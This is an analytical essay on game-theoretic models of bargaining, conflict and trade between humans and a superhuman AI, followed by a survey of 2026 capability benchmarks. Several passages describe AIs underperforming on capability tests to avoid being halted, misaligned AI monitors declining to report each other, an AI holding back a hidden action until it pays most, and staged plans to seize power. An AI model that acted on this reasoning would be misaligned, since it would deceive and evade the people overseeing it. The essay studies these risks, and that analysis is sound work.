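Mohseni asks whether a deal with an AI leaves humans better off than they were before the AI existed. His paper is a new preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

In his model, humans get a share *x* of one unit of resources, and an AI gets the rest. The humans' payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. This payoff rises with *x*, but with diminishing returns. Before the AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, so their no-interaction baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If the AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, a share of 0.1 leaves humans as well off as before, because 10 × 0.1 = 1.

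An AI with capability κ and independence θ produces κ times its share of the resources if humans get enough to keep helping it. Otherwise, it produces only θ times that amount. Its baseline is κθ, the amount it could produce with all the resources and no human help.

Suppose first that the AI has no concern for humans. If it leaves them a share *x* that sustains their help, it produces κ(1 − *x*). It therefore gains from the relationship only if

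κ(1 − *x*) > κθ

Capability appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, which leaves *x* < 1 − θ. The AI will therefore give up less than 1 − θ, the fraction of its output that depends on humans. A deal can benefit both the AI and humans only if 1 − θ exceeds both the share humans need to be as well off as before and the share they need to keep working for the AI.

Let these shares be 0.1 and 0.05. If θ is 0.8, any human share between 0.1 and 0.2 benefits both. At a share of 0.15, an AI with a capability of 1 produces 0.85 instead of 0.8, and an AI with a capability of 10,000 produces 8,500 instead of 8,000. If θ is 0.95, an AI of either capability will give humans less than 0.05, which is not enough.

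Comparative advantage can therefore hold and still fail to protect humans. If human work adds anything, θ is below 1 and humans have something to trade. But in this example, trade protects them only if they account for more than a tenth of what the AI produces.

Capability cancels out only because Mohseni holds independence (θ) fixed. That makes sense if the AI's output depends on power stations that only people can run, since a more capable AI would lose more without them, but less so if humans add a fixed amount of work. Suppose the AI needs 160 repairs and humans do 16 of them, so θ is 0.9. If the AI becomes ten times as productive and humans still do 16, it can do 1,440 of 1,456 repairs without them, and θ rises to almost 0.99.

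Mohseni assumes without proof that more capable AIs will be more independent, as he does with their other advantages. He mentions that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, so the AI might always depend on people. Analysts should therefore track how much of the supply of chips, electricity and maintenance still requires people, in addition to AI systems' test results.

### Being needed and still losing

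Humans and an AI may not reach a deal that benefits both, even if one exists. Bargaining guarantees humans only their disagreement point, which is what they get if talks fail, and an AI may be able to push that below what they would have had without any interaction. If talks fail, humans might lose a war, or the AI might outbid them for land and energy. Mohseni represents this with δ, the fraction of their original payoff that humans lose.

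Suppose δ is 0.5, so that humans would get about 0.32 without a deal. The AI depends on them completely (θ = 0) but has all the bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient or can commit first. Its best offer is a share of 0.05, which is enough to keep them working. At ten times their former productivity, this share gives them a payoff of about 0.39. They accept because this is more than they would get without a deal, but it is 38 per cent less than they got before the AI existed.

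Competition between AIs can improve these terms for humans. If several AIs bid for the exclusive help of humans, they drive the human share up to 1 − θ, the full value of that help. This maximum still falls to zero as the AIs stop needing human help, and copies of one model might not bid against each other.

Competition between humans reduces what they can get from the AI. If several identical groups can each supply what it needs, they undercut each other until the group that makes the sale gets only its disagreement payoff, which is what it would have had without a deal. For example, if two countries could each supply all the electricity an AI needed, the AI would pay little for it, even if it could not do without electricity, unless the countries agreed to sell jointly.

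A group that controls a chokepoint, such as the supply of advanced chips, can do much better. In Mohseni's example, 5 per cent of people control what the AI needs. They stay above their baseline even if the AI has no concern for them, until its independence exceeds 0.92. The other 95 per cent need the AI to be highly aligned even when its independence is only 0.5. This result depends on Mohseni's assumptions that they have less bargaining power and that conflict is more harmful to them. Without both assumptions, they would need no alignment at that level of independence. People who control computing may not use their leverage for everyone's benefit.

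Humans might also be able to threaten the AI. If they can destroy a fraction γ of what it could produce, it will leave them up to 1 − θ + γ. If the AI is fully independent of humans (θ = 1) and their requirement is 0.1, they can stay above their baseline only if γ is more than 0.1. Being able to destroy 10 units of output would be enough against an AI that could produce 50, but not against one that could produce 1,000. Mohseni does not count this relationship as mutualism, because the AI would be better off if humans did not exist.

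### How much the AI would have to care

Once an AI neither needs humans nor fears them, only its goals can give it a reason to leave them what they need. It weights their payoff by its alignment, α, and its own output by 1 − α. Leaving humans the share that restores their baseline, *x*ₕ, costs the AI κ*x*ₕ of output. In return, it raises the humans' payoff from zero to their baseline, *b*. The AI prefers this to keeping everything only if α*b* > (1 − α)κ*x*ₕ, or

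α > κ*x*ₕ / (κ*x*ₕ + *b*)

This is a lower bound however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it will give humans more than *x*ₕ only if it still prefers giving them the next unit to keeping it, which requires somewhat more alignment. The table uses *b* = 0.63 and, except in the last row, *x*ₕ = 0.1.

| AI's capability | Lower bound on alignment | Requirement if the AI has all the bargaining power |
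|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.9994 | 0.9996 |
| Any level, if *s* always equals κ | 0.61 | 0.73 |

These numbers are unsuitable as targets for AI developers because they depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs. If we counted the AI's output in hundreds, a capability of 100 would become a capability of 1, and the lower bound would drop from 0.94 to 0.14 without any change in the AI. Mohseni concludes only that, for any fixed choice of units, the required alignment approaches 1 if the AI's use for resources grows without limit relative to the value humans get from them.

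In the last row, that condition fails, and resources become more productive in human hands as fast as the AI becomes more capable. Humans then need an ever smaller share, and the amount the AI gives up to provide it stays the same. This case best supports the view that a rich enough AI could easily spare the resources to keep humans. Yudkowsky himself calculates that the bodies of eight billion people run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

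Even if supporting humans takes few resources, an AI that gives no weight to them would lose a little output by doing so and gain nothing. An AI that does care about humans would still give up more output over time unless the share of resources they need shrinks as fast as its ability to use those resources grows. If its capability rises a hundredfold while that share falls to a tenth, it gives up ten times as much output. Humans need a certain amount of food and living space, so their share probably can't shrink indefinitely unless the total stock of resources grows.

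The AI's goals might instead be satiable. An AI that has no use for more than half of all resources would lose nothing by leaving the rest to humans, so even slight concern for them would be enough. Mohseni tested this by varying the other parameters. When the AI was very independent and had strong bargaining power, and conflict was very damaging to humans, the median alignment required was 0.98 if the value of the AI's output grew with its capability and 0.51 if it did not.

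Yudkowsky gives several reasons not to expect AIs whose wants can be satisfied. If an AI escaped to the woods and lived contentedly off a small solar panel, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. Companies make more money from AIs that persist with hard problems. Even a contented AI might build a more ambitious successor to save itself effort. He also cites OpenAI's o1, which in a 2024 security test found a way around a broken test machine and completed its task.

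The o1 example shows persistence at a set task, which is different from wanting unlimited resources. A company could sell an AI that works tirelessly on a problem and then stops. Yudkowsky's point about developers is more convincing, because many of them would have to avoid giving their AIs insatiable goals. Otherwise, the satiable AIs would have to restrain the rest, which might require far more resources than they wanted for themselves.

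### Would it bother to harm humans?

An AI that doesn't need humans may also have little reason to attack them. In the discussion below his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that as humans lost influence, harming them would become easier for AIs but also less important. Most people today have no quarrel with hunter-gatherers, who lack the power to get in their way. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's governments, people would have much more reason to oppose them.

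Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get everything it wants without touching what humans have. Humans then keep their baseline even if bargaining fails. But the relationship no longer benefits both sides, and the AI's indifference protects humans only as long as it has no use for their land and energy. An AI with insatiable goals would always have a use for both.

Barnett considers a similar worry, that AIs might treat humans as people treat wild animals, clearing their habitats without intending to hurt them. He expects humans to fare better for three reasons. Humans can negotiate and make agreements. They might also enhance their own abilities with technology. And today's AIs may want rules that protect less capable agents, because they could become the less capable ones when more advanced AIs appear.

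The comparison with ants raises the same issue. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a discussion of Restrepo's chapter, note that some people expect an AGI to find useful exchanges even with beings as weak as ants, since its time has an opportunity cost. Goldstein's remark about people stepping on ant-hills suggests the opposite. Ants are a poor model for humans in one respect, because nobody can offer ants a contract. But a deal that is possible may still not be worthwhile. A builder who could speak to ants might hire them to clean the site, or might still prefer to keep the site to himself.

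Biology offers more encouraging examples of very unequal partners. Mitochondria, which supply energy to their host cells, have lasted even though most of their genes have moved into the host's nucleus. Domesticated animals often live alongside people in enormous numbers. Mohseni replies that such relationships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do one of their essential jobs. Domestication might give humans safe and comfortable lives, but the AI would set the terms.

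Comfort might not be enough for people who want to be able to correct the AI. Suppose this control accounts for half the weight in humans' payoff, and full control would give them a 50 per cent chance of correcting the AI. In Mohseni's model, an AI that has all the bargaining power and has fully achieved a limited goal will then accept their control only if its alignment is at least 0.5. If full control would make correction certain, the minimum rises to 0.67, because better oversight threatens more of what the AI values. Some alignment is therefore necessary for the AI to accept human control, even if its goals can be fully satisfied and feeding humans takes almost no resources.

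One commenter on Barnett's essay objected that AIs without any concern for humans could agree among themselves to take everything humans own. Negotiation would not necessarily help, because the AIs could demand payment for not attacking, then demand more as humans grew weaker. Barnett replied that even then, humans would probably not be worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would make the economy so much more productive. This may be true as long as humans keep a large enough share of the gains. In Mohseni's model, growth alone does not guarantee that share, because the deal depends on what humans would have if they refused it, and an AI can reduce that.

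Laws could limit what AIs can take. The economist Robin Hanson, whose view Mohseni discusses, hopes that humans could live on income from their property under laws that all parties accept. Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights relies on courts. Mohseni answers that someone has to enforce these laws once humans have lost their leverage. If the enforcer is another AI, the outcome depends on that AI's goals. If a constraint inside each AI makes it obey the law, that constraint is a form of alignment.

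Barnett's point about future AIs suggests a third possibility, in which AIs enforce property rights because each of them benefits from the system. They might then protect human property even if they cared nothing for humans. But the AIs would need a reason to include humans. They could protect the property of older AIs and still leave human land unprotected, much as human societies have respected citizens' property while taking outsiders' property.

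### Commitment and selection

If humans expect a worse deal later, they might stop an AI from becoming independent while they still can, just as a declining power may start a war. They do so in a two-period version of Mohseni's model. This is inefficient if some later division would have suited both sides better. A binding promise from the AI would solve the problem, as one from the rising power would in the case of war, so Mohseni recommends creating ways to make such a promise while humans can still halt the transition.

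Partial alignment can make inefficient halts more common. In one numerical example, Mohseni varied how independent the AI would later become and how much bargaining power it would have. With no alignment, humans halted inefficiently in 65 per cent of cases. At an alignment of 0.8, the figure rose to 86 per cent, because the AI already treated humans well and they had more to lose. It fell to 43 per cent at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. These percentages apply only to the cases he chose and do not measure how likely such a halt is in reality.

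A policy of halting any AI found to be highly capable also gives such an AI a reason to underperform in tests. Suppose the AI values continued operation at 10, hiding its capability lowers its payoff by 3 whether or not it is caught, and evaluators notice the deception 60 per cent of the time. Hiding then has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1, compared with 0 if the AI shows what it can do. An aligned AI faces the same incentive as a misaligned one, so humans could not tell from the deception whether the AI was aligned.

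Even if developers build aligned AIs, those AIs may not remain the most common. Mohseni supposes that variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant that leaves a tenth of its resources to humans then multiplies more slowly than a misaligned one that leaves nothing, unless sanctions take, on average, at least a tenth of the misaligned variant's resources. If being caught means losing half its resources, monitors have to catch at least a fifth of misaligned variants to offset their advantage.

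If the monitors are AIs from the same population, the misaligned ones do not report each other, so misaligned variants die out only while their share of the population is below a tipping point. Suppose the expected sanction is 40 per cent when nearly all AIs are aligned. If aligned AIs leave humans a tenth of their resources, the tipping point is 75 per cent. If they leave three-tenths, it falls to 25 per cent, so monitoring has to be better when aligned AIs are more generous.

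One generous AI cannot easily make up for others that give less. When several AIs care about humans, each benefits from what the rest give and would prefer that they do the giving. Mohseni shows that, without sanctions, if even one AI with resources is less aligned than a single AI would need to be, the human share eventually drops to the baseline level or lower, because that AI keeps more and grows faster.

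All these results assume that keeping more resources makes a variant spread faster. At present, developers and customers decide which AI models spread, and a company can delete one that behaves badly. If aligned variants left a tenth of their resources to humans, catching and deleting slightly more than a tenth of misaligned variants would be enough to stop their spread, because a deleted variant loses everything. Once AIs own the computers they run on, a developer can no longer delete them at will, and somebody else has to be strong enough to take their resources away.

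## Can game theory model a player whose moves humans cannot foresee?

To find an equilibrium, an analyst needs a list of everything each side can do and the payoffs from every combination. In most models of human–AI conflict, the AI can attack, ignore humans, trade or refuse an offer. A superhuman AGI might also have options that no human has thought of, and adding even one to the list can change the result. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) quotes a similar complaint made in 1972 by the economist George Shackle, who considered surprise the most powerful element in war and thought game theory eliminated it by treating each player "like a chess player of super-human intellectual range" who knows everything that can happen.

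### Vinge's problem

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The article *Vingean uncertainty* recounts that when he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended this claim to forecasting, arguing that the creation of superhuman intelligence would be a point at which "our models must be discarded".

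Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind that runs much faster, from a "strong" kind that thinks in ways humans can't. Given enough time, people could follow the reasoning of a merely fast mind, but they might not have that long. A mind that ran a million times faster than its captors could do almost two years of planning in one of their minutes. In an online discussion of his ideas by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge made the more modest claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before.

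In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives a short proof that people cannot precisely and consistently predict what a smarter system will do. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions as the system and so would be as smart as it is, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than any person. Yampolskiy accepts that people might still predict its actions better than chance.

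The proof does not rule out humans predicting many of the AI's decisions, because some decisions are easy. A beginner can often foresee that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen. A person might also predict a program's decisions by running a copy of it, which would require no special intelligence. Ismail in effect gives humans such a copy when he assumes they can read the machine's strategy. Without a copy, they have no general method for listing what a cleverer opponent might do.

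### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The usual reply is that people can predict an outcome without predicting the moves. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, often made moves its programmers could not have foreseen, but they knew it would try to win. "Vingean uncertainty" means being less sure of an agent's actions and more sure of their result.

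*Vingean uncertainty* describes an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. It picks each move at random, using the probabilities that an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves, so the observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players. But the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A strange move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, but if Deep Blue made it, the observer has probably missed the reason for it.

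Observers could make this prediction about Deep Blue because they knew its goal, the rules of chess and how well it played. They would know much less about an AGI acting in the world.

Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal, but the developers of a misaligned AI may not know its goals. People could still infer some of what it would seek, just as they could guess that superconducting cables in an alien machine carried electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Almost any ambitious goal requires energy, so the AI would probably want energy. Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, expects economic rationality to make some behaviour of competing superintelligent agents predictable. But people could not infer from any of this how much energy would be enough for the AI, and that amount may determine whether it leaves any for humans.

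A bigger problem is that humans may not know which rules constrain the other player. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock over the board. At tic-tac-toe, a person who knows the basic strategy can always draw against a perfect player. That strategy wouldn't protect the person from a machine that could turn its circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The example is fanciful, but in a war, the laws of physics may be the only rules that both sides have to follow.

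People might not recognise a winning move even when they saw it. Yudkowsky imagines showing a drawing of an air conditioner to someone from the 11th century, who would not know enough physics to see why it would cool a house.

Knowing the goal and the rules is also not enough to predict the winner. Deep Blue had the same goal and rules in 1996, when it lost its first match to Kasparov. Forecasts about today's chess engines are reliable because the engines have played so many games, but humans have never fought an AGI. Hal Finney was more optimistic in the 1998 discussion. He observed that butterflies avoid large animals and cockroaches thrive among people, so even insects predict humans well enough for some purposes. However, insects evolved these reactions over many generations as those with worse reactions died, while humans may get only one chance to learn how a superhuman AGI fights.

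The terms of peace depend on how much a war would harm each side as well as on who would win it, so even a reliable forecast that the AI would win would not determine them.

### Games with unawareness

Standard game theory can deal with players who don't know which weapon an enemy has, as long as they know every weapon it could have. Games with unawareness also allow for players who haven't thought of some of the possibilities. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) uses several game trees, one for an all-knowing modeller and others for the views that players might hold. At each turn, the model specifies which game the player about to move believes to be the real one. *Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg, 2021) likewise uses a collection of standard games, which describe how each player sees the game, how each thinks the others see it, and so on. Heifetz, Meier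 and Schipper (2013) arrange the games in a partial order, from poorer to richer descriptions of the situation, and *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* (Schipper, 2023) develops their version further.

In Halpern and Rêgo's generalised equilibrium, players choose a best response in the game they think they are playing. Every game of this kind has at least one such equilibrium, but it may be bad for everybody. In one example, player A can stop, which gives both players 1, or let player B choose between an outcome that gives A nothing and B 2 and one that gives A 2 and B 3. If A is unaware of the better outcome, A stops. Humans could make the same mistake with an AI if they couldn't imagine what it could do for them.

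Players can also do badly when they know every action but are wrong about what the other side knows. In an example of Feinberg's, one player has a secret action. Suppose this is a human plan to disable an AI. Humans believe the AI expects an equilibrium worth 3 to each side, so they use the plan, expecting to get 4. But the AI knows about the plan, and knows that humans think it doesn't. It prepares for the plan, so humans get 0 and the AI gets 1. If the plan had been common knowledge, each side would have got 2 in the game's only equilibrium.

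### A hidden third action

Suppose humans can either trade with an AI or isolate it. They believe it can only cooperate or cheat, but it has a third option. Both sides choose at the same time. The table gives the humans' payoff first.

| | AI cooperates | AI cheats | AI takes the hidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans trade | 6, 6 | 4, 3 | 0, 10 |
| Humans isolate the AI | 3, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 3 |

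In the two columns that humans know about, trade is better for humans whatever the AI does, and cooperation is better for the AI whatever humans do. Humans therefore calculate that the only equilibrium is for them to trade and the AI to cooperate, which gives each side 6. But the hidden action gives the AI more than cooperation in both rows, so it takes that action. Humans trade, expecting 6, and get nothing, while the AI gets 10.

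If humans had known about the third column, they would have isolated the AI, and the payoffs would have been 2 for humans and 3 for the AI. The hidden action helps the AI only while humans are unaware of it. Once they know, the AI would be better off without it, so it has a reason to give it up in a way they can verify.

Schipper studies a similar case, in which a manager is aware of only two of her agent's three actions. She delegates a task and gets a payoff of 0, while the agent gets 10. Schipper does not consider this an equilibrium, because next time she will know about the third action and do the work herself. He calls such games "self-destroying" and shows that rational play and discovery can always lead to a game in which nobody discovers anything new.

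Humans would benefit from such a process only if they survived the first surprise. Even then, they might never discover an action that the AI didn't use. Schipper also assumes that players care only about the current round, which excludes an AI that saves its hidden action until it would gain the most from using it. Because an AI could wait in this way, years of peaceful trade would be only weak evidence that it had no hidden action.

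Humans might suspect that the AI has a hidden action without knowing what it is. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual move", whose consequences the player has to guess. They compare this guess to a chess program's evaluation of a position when it can't search any further.

In the example, let q be the probability that the AI has a hidden action and uses it, and let L be what humans would get if it did so while they were trading. Assume that the AI otherwise cooperates, and that isolation still leaves humans with 2 if the AI uses the hidden action. Trade is then worth 6(1 − q) + Lq to humans, and isolation is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q. They should isolate the AI if

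q > 3 / (5 − L)

If L is 0, as in the table, humans should isolate the AI only if q is above 60 per cent. The threshold falls to 20 per cent if L is −10, and to 3 per cent if L is −95. A slight suspicion of a catastrophe can therefore be enough to make humans give up trade, even if the AI has nothing to hide. Humans can make this calculation without knowing what the hidden action is, but they would have little evidence for their guesses about q and L.

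Suspicion justifies isolation only if isolation offers some protection. If the hidden action were equally harmful whether humans chose trade or isolation, trade would remain the better choice however likely they thought the action was, short of certainty. Suspicion can also favour peace. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that a country might make peace overtures if it suspected that an enemy had a technology the country could not conceive of.

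In all these models, the modeller knows every action, including those a player is unaware of. Analysts of a superhuman AGI are in the position of the unaware player. They can show that an unforeseen action would overturn an equilibrium, but they cannot identify that action.

### Rival or natural disaster

Some readers of Goldstein's work object that a vastly superior AI would not be a rival. One compares it to a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein leaves such AIs out of his analysis.

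Unlike a hurricane, an AI might respond to what people do. Suppose humans can protect one of two cities, worth 60 and 40 units. A storm is equally likely to hit either city and destroys it if it is unprotected. Humans should protect the larger city, for an expected loss of 0.5 × 40 = 20. An AI that wants to do as much damage as possible changes the best strategy. If it can see which city humans have protected, it attacks the other, and they lose at least 40. If it can't, humans can limit their expected loss to 24 by choosing at random, protecting the larger city 60 per cent of the time. If they always protected the larger city, as they would against the storm, the AI could work this out and attack the smaller one, and they would lose 40.

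The objection is more convincing if the AI has a dominant strategy, because humans can then only prepare for it, as they would for a storm. The hidden action in the trading example is dominant, so humans who know about it need only compare the 0 they would get by trading with the 2 they would get by isolating the AI. But humans have to analyze the AI's payoffs to find out whether it has a dominant strategy, and the answer may change as the AI grows stronger. An AI that humans can still switch off has a reason to consider how they will react. An AI also differs from a storm in that humans can decide not to build it.

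### Results that survive hidden actions

Some conclusions hold however many unforeseen actions the AI has. If one of its known actions always gives it more than another, it will not choose the worse one, as long as humans have its payoffs right. In the trading example, the AI never cheats, whether or not it has a third option. In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, it will not simply ignore humans, because attacking is always better for it. But it might prefer an unforeseen option to attacking, so the prediction that both sides attack is less secure. Conclusions about what humans should do are also less secure. In the trading example, trade was the better choice for humans against both of the actions they knew about, but not against the third.

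Some bounds on payoffs also hold when the AI has moves that humans cannot foresee. Extra options for the AI cannot reduce the payoff it can guarantee itself, or increase the payoff that humans can guarantee themselves. In the bargaining model with evenly matched sides, humans could get between 0.4 and 0.6 of the resources. If the AI has an unknown weapon, they still cannot expect more than 0.6, but they might get much less than 0.4.

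Physics also limits what an AI can do. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggests using physical laws to rule out some futures. An AI that runs on chips needs electricity, however clever it is. It is less certain that it needs people to supply the electricity, because it might find another way to run power stations. In Mohseni's model, unknown alternatives to human help can only make the AI more independent, so an estimate based on the known alternatives still gives an upper limit on what an AI with no concern for humans will leave them in return for their help. The true limit may be much lower.

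Game theory can't predict exact bargaining shares if the AI may have actions that humans cannot foresee. In the earlier example of the Nash solution, humans get 40 of the 100 units and the AI gets 60, because without a deal they would get 20 and 40. If the AI has a hidden action that would get it 70 without a deal, it will refuse the 60. Both sides would do better with a split of 25 and 75 than with no deal, but humans have no reason to offer it unless they believe the AI has such an action. They might infer this from the refusal, as an observer would from one of Deep Blue's strange moves. But an AI with no hidden action could also refuse, to make humans believe it has one.

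## How close are existing systems to what the premise describes?

No existing AI system outperforms humans at essentially all tasks. By November 2026, the best systems could solve almost all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, and they changed more minds in text conversations than champion debaters did. But they did badly at open-ended research, often failed at long tasks, and still needed people to supply their chips and electricity. The tests don't show how these systems would fare against a government or an army, the contest most models of human–AI conflict describe.

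### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. The hardest problems, Tier 4, are at the level of mathematical research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model, gives Astra's Tier 4 score as 98 per cent. The software company Vellum reproduces the more exact figure of 97.6 per cent from OpenAI's table, along with the scores of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.1 (87.8 per cent) and Claude Opus 5 (73.2 per cent).

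Few mathematicians can solve research problems far outside their own field, so Astra is probably better at the whole set than any one person, though not necessarily better at each problem than the specialist who wrote it. The test also covers only questions with known answers. OpenAI says Astra has also helped solve long-standing open problems, which is more impressive, although "helped" leaves unclear how much people contributed.

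ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player learns an unfamiliar game. The games come without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends partly on how many actions they need. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game), which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations, using features OpenAI had designed for its models.

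The lower figure is the right one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, used the standard harness. Its score of 7.8 per cent is therefore not directly comparable with Astra's 99.9 per cent, though many people contrasted the two. The higher figure matters more for strategic analysis, because an AI in a conflict would use the best software it had.

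The human standard in this test is modest. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and set the standard for each level at the median number of actions among players who finished it. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than that on 96 per cent of levels. It is more efficient than a typical successful player, but may or may not be better than the best. People have solved every game, though not necessarily the same person each time. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real-life situations.

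Astra's results on other tests are much less even. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that Astra came last in OpenAI's own tables on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, and fourth on an index of general ability. It scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but only 39 per cent on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Part of the perfect score may therefore reflect familiarity with old flaws rather than skill at finding new ones. The premise covers essentially all tasks, so an AI's worst results matter as much as its best.

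### Persuasion

An AI that could change people's minds might not need to defeat them. For example, it could persuade engineers to connect it to the internet.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and all were older than Astra.

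| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters were skilled and had good reason to try hard. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a later experiment, 43 of them returned and practised against the AI that had beaten them, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

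The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied the coached debaters. Conversations that contained more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

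This is a real advantage, because nobody would slow the AI down in an actual dispute. But it is closer to that of the fast lawyer from the discussion of definitions than to that of someone with deeper insight into people. Humans could reduce it by limiting how much an AI may send them, or by letting another AI check its claims.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

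These effects faded. Among participants the researchers recontacted five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants had also signed up for paid studies and were talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they tested. Compared with the groups in the table, though, AI was clearly superhuman at persuasion by text, with an advantage of about 5 to 8 points on a 100-point scale.

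### Forecasting

The seasonal Metaculus Cup is a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. On 5 September 2026, an AI won it for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

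The cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. In a stricter comparison in spring 2026, Metaculus set a team of ten professionals against a team of leading bots on 99 questions about events in the following months. The professionals finished 1.25 points ahead on average, which could easily be chance, compared with 20 points ahead in the second quarter of 2025. But nine of the ten professionals each had a higher total score than any bot.

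In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result for "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared current AIs with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair because superforecasters in 2026 can use AI for research and may predict better than those in 2024.

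Strategy also requires conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if someone took a particular action. Before an AI cuts off a city's electricity, it needs to know how humans would respond and how that differs from what they would do otherwise. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that AIs did significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts there thought AIs were still behind the top superforecasters. There is also no good test of AI forecasts over many years, because today's AI forecasters have not existed long enough. An AI that predicts next month's oil price better than anyone could still misjudge how a government would react to a threat.

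### Long and open-ended tasks

METR rates AI models by their time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. By May 2026, METR considered results above 16 hours unreliable. A test with few tasks longer than that can show that a model has passed 16 hours, but not by how much.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, though METR had to estimate how long people would need for them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit METR's earlier finding that task length doubled about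 every four months.

Completing a task half the time is not very useful when failure has serious consequences. Suppose an AI's plan to seize power has five stages, each of which would take a person a week, and the plan fails if any stage fails. If each stage has a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has a 3 per cent chance. At 80 per cent per stage, the plan's chance is 33 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 95 per cent. An AI that can retry a failed stage will do much better, but only if the failure doesn't alert the people it is acting against.

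The models did worse on tasks without a clear right answer. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easier in coding and mathematics than in choosing a research direction.

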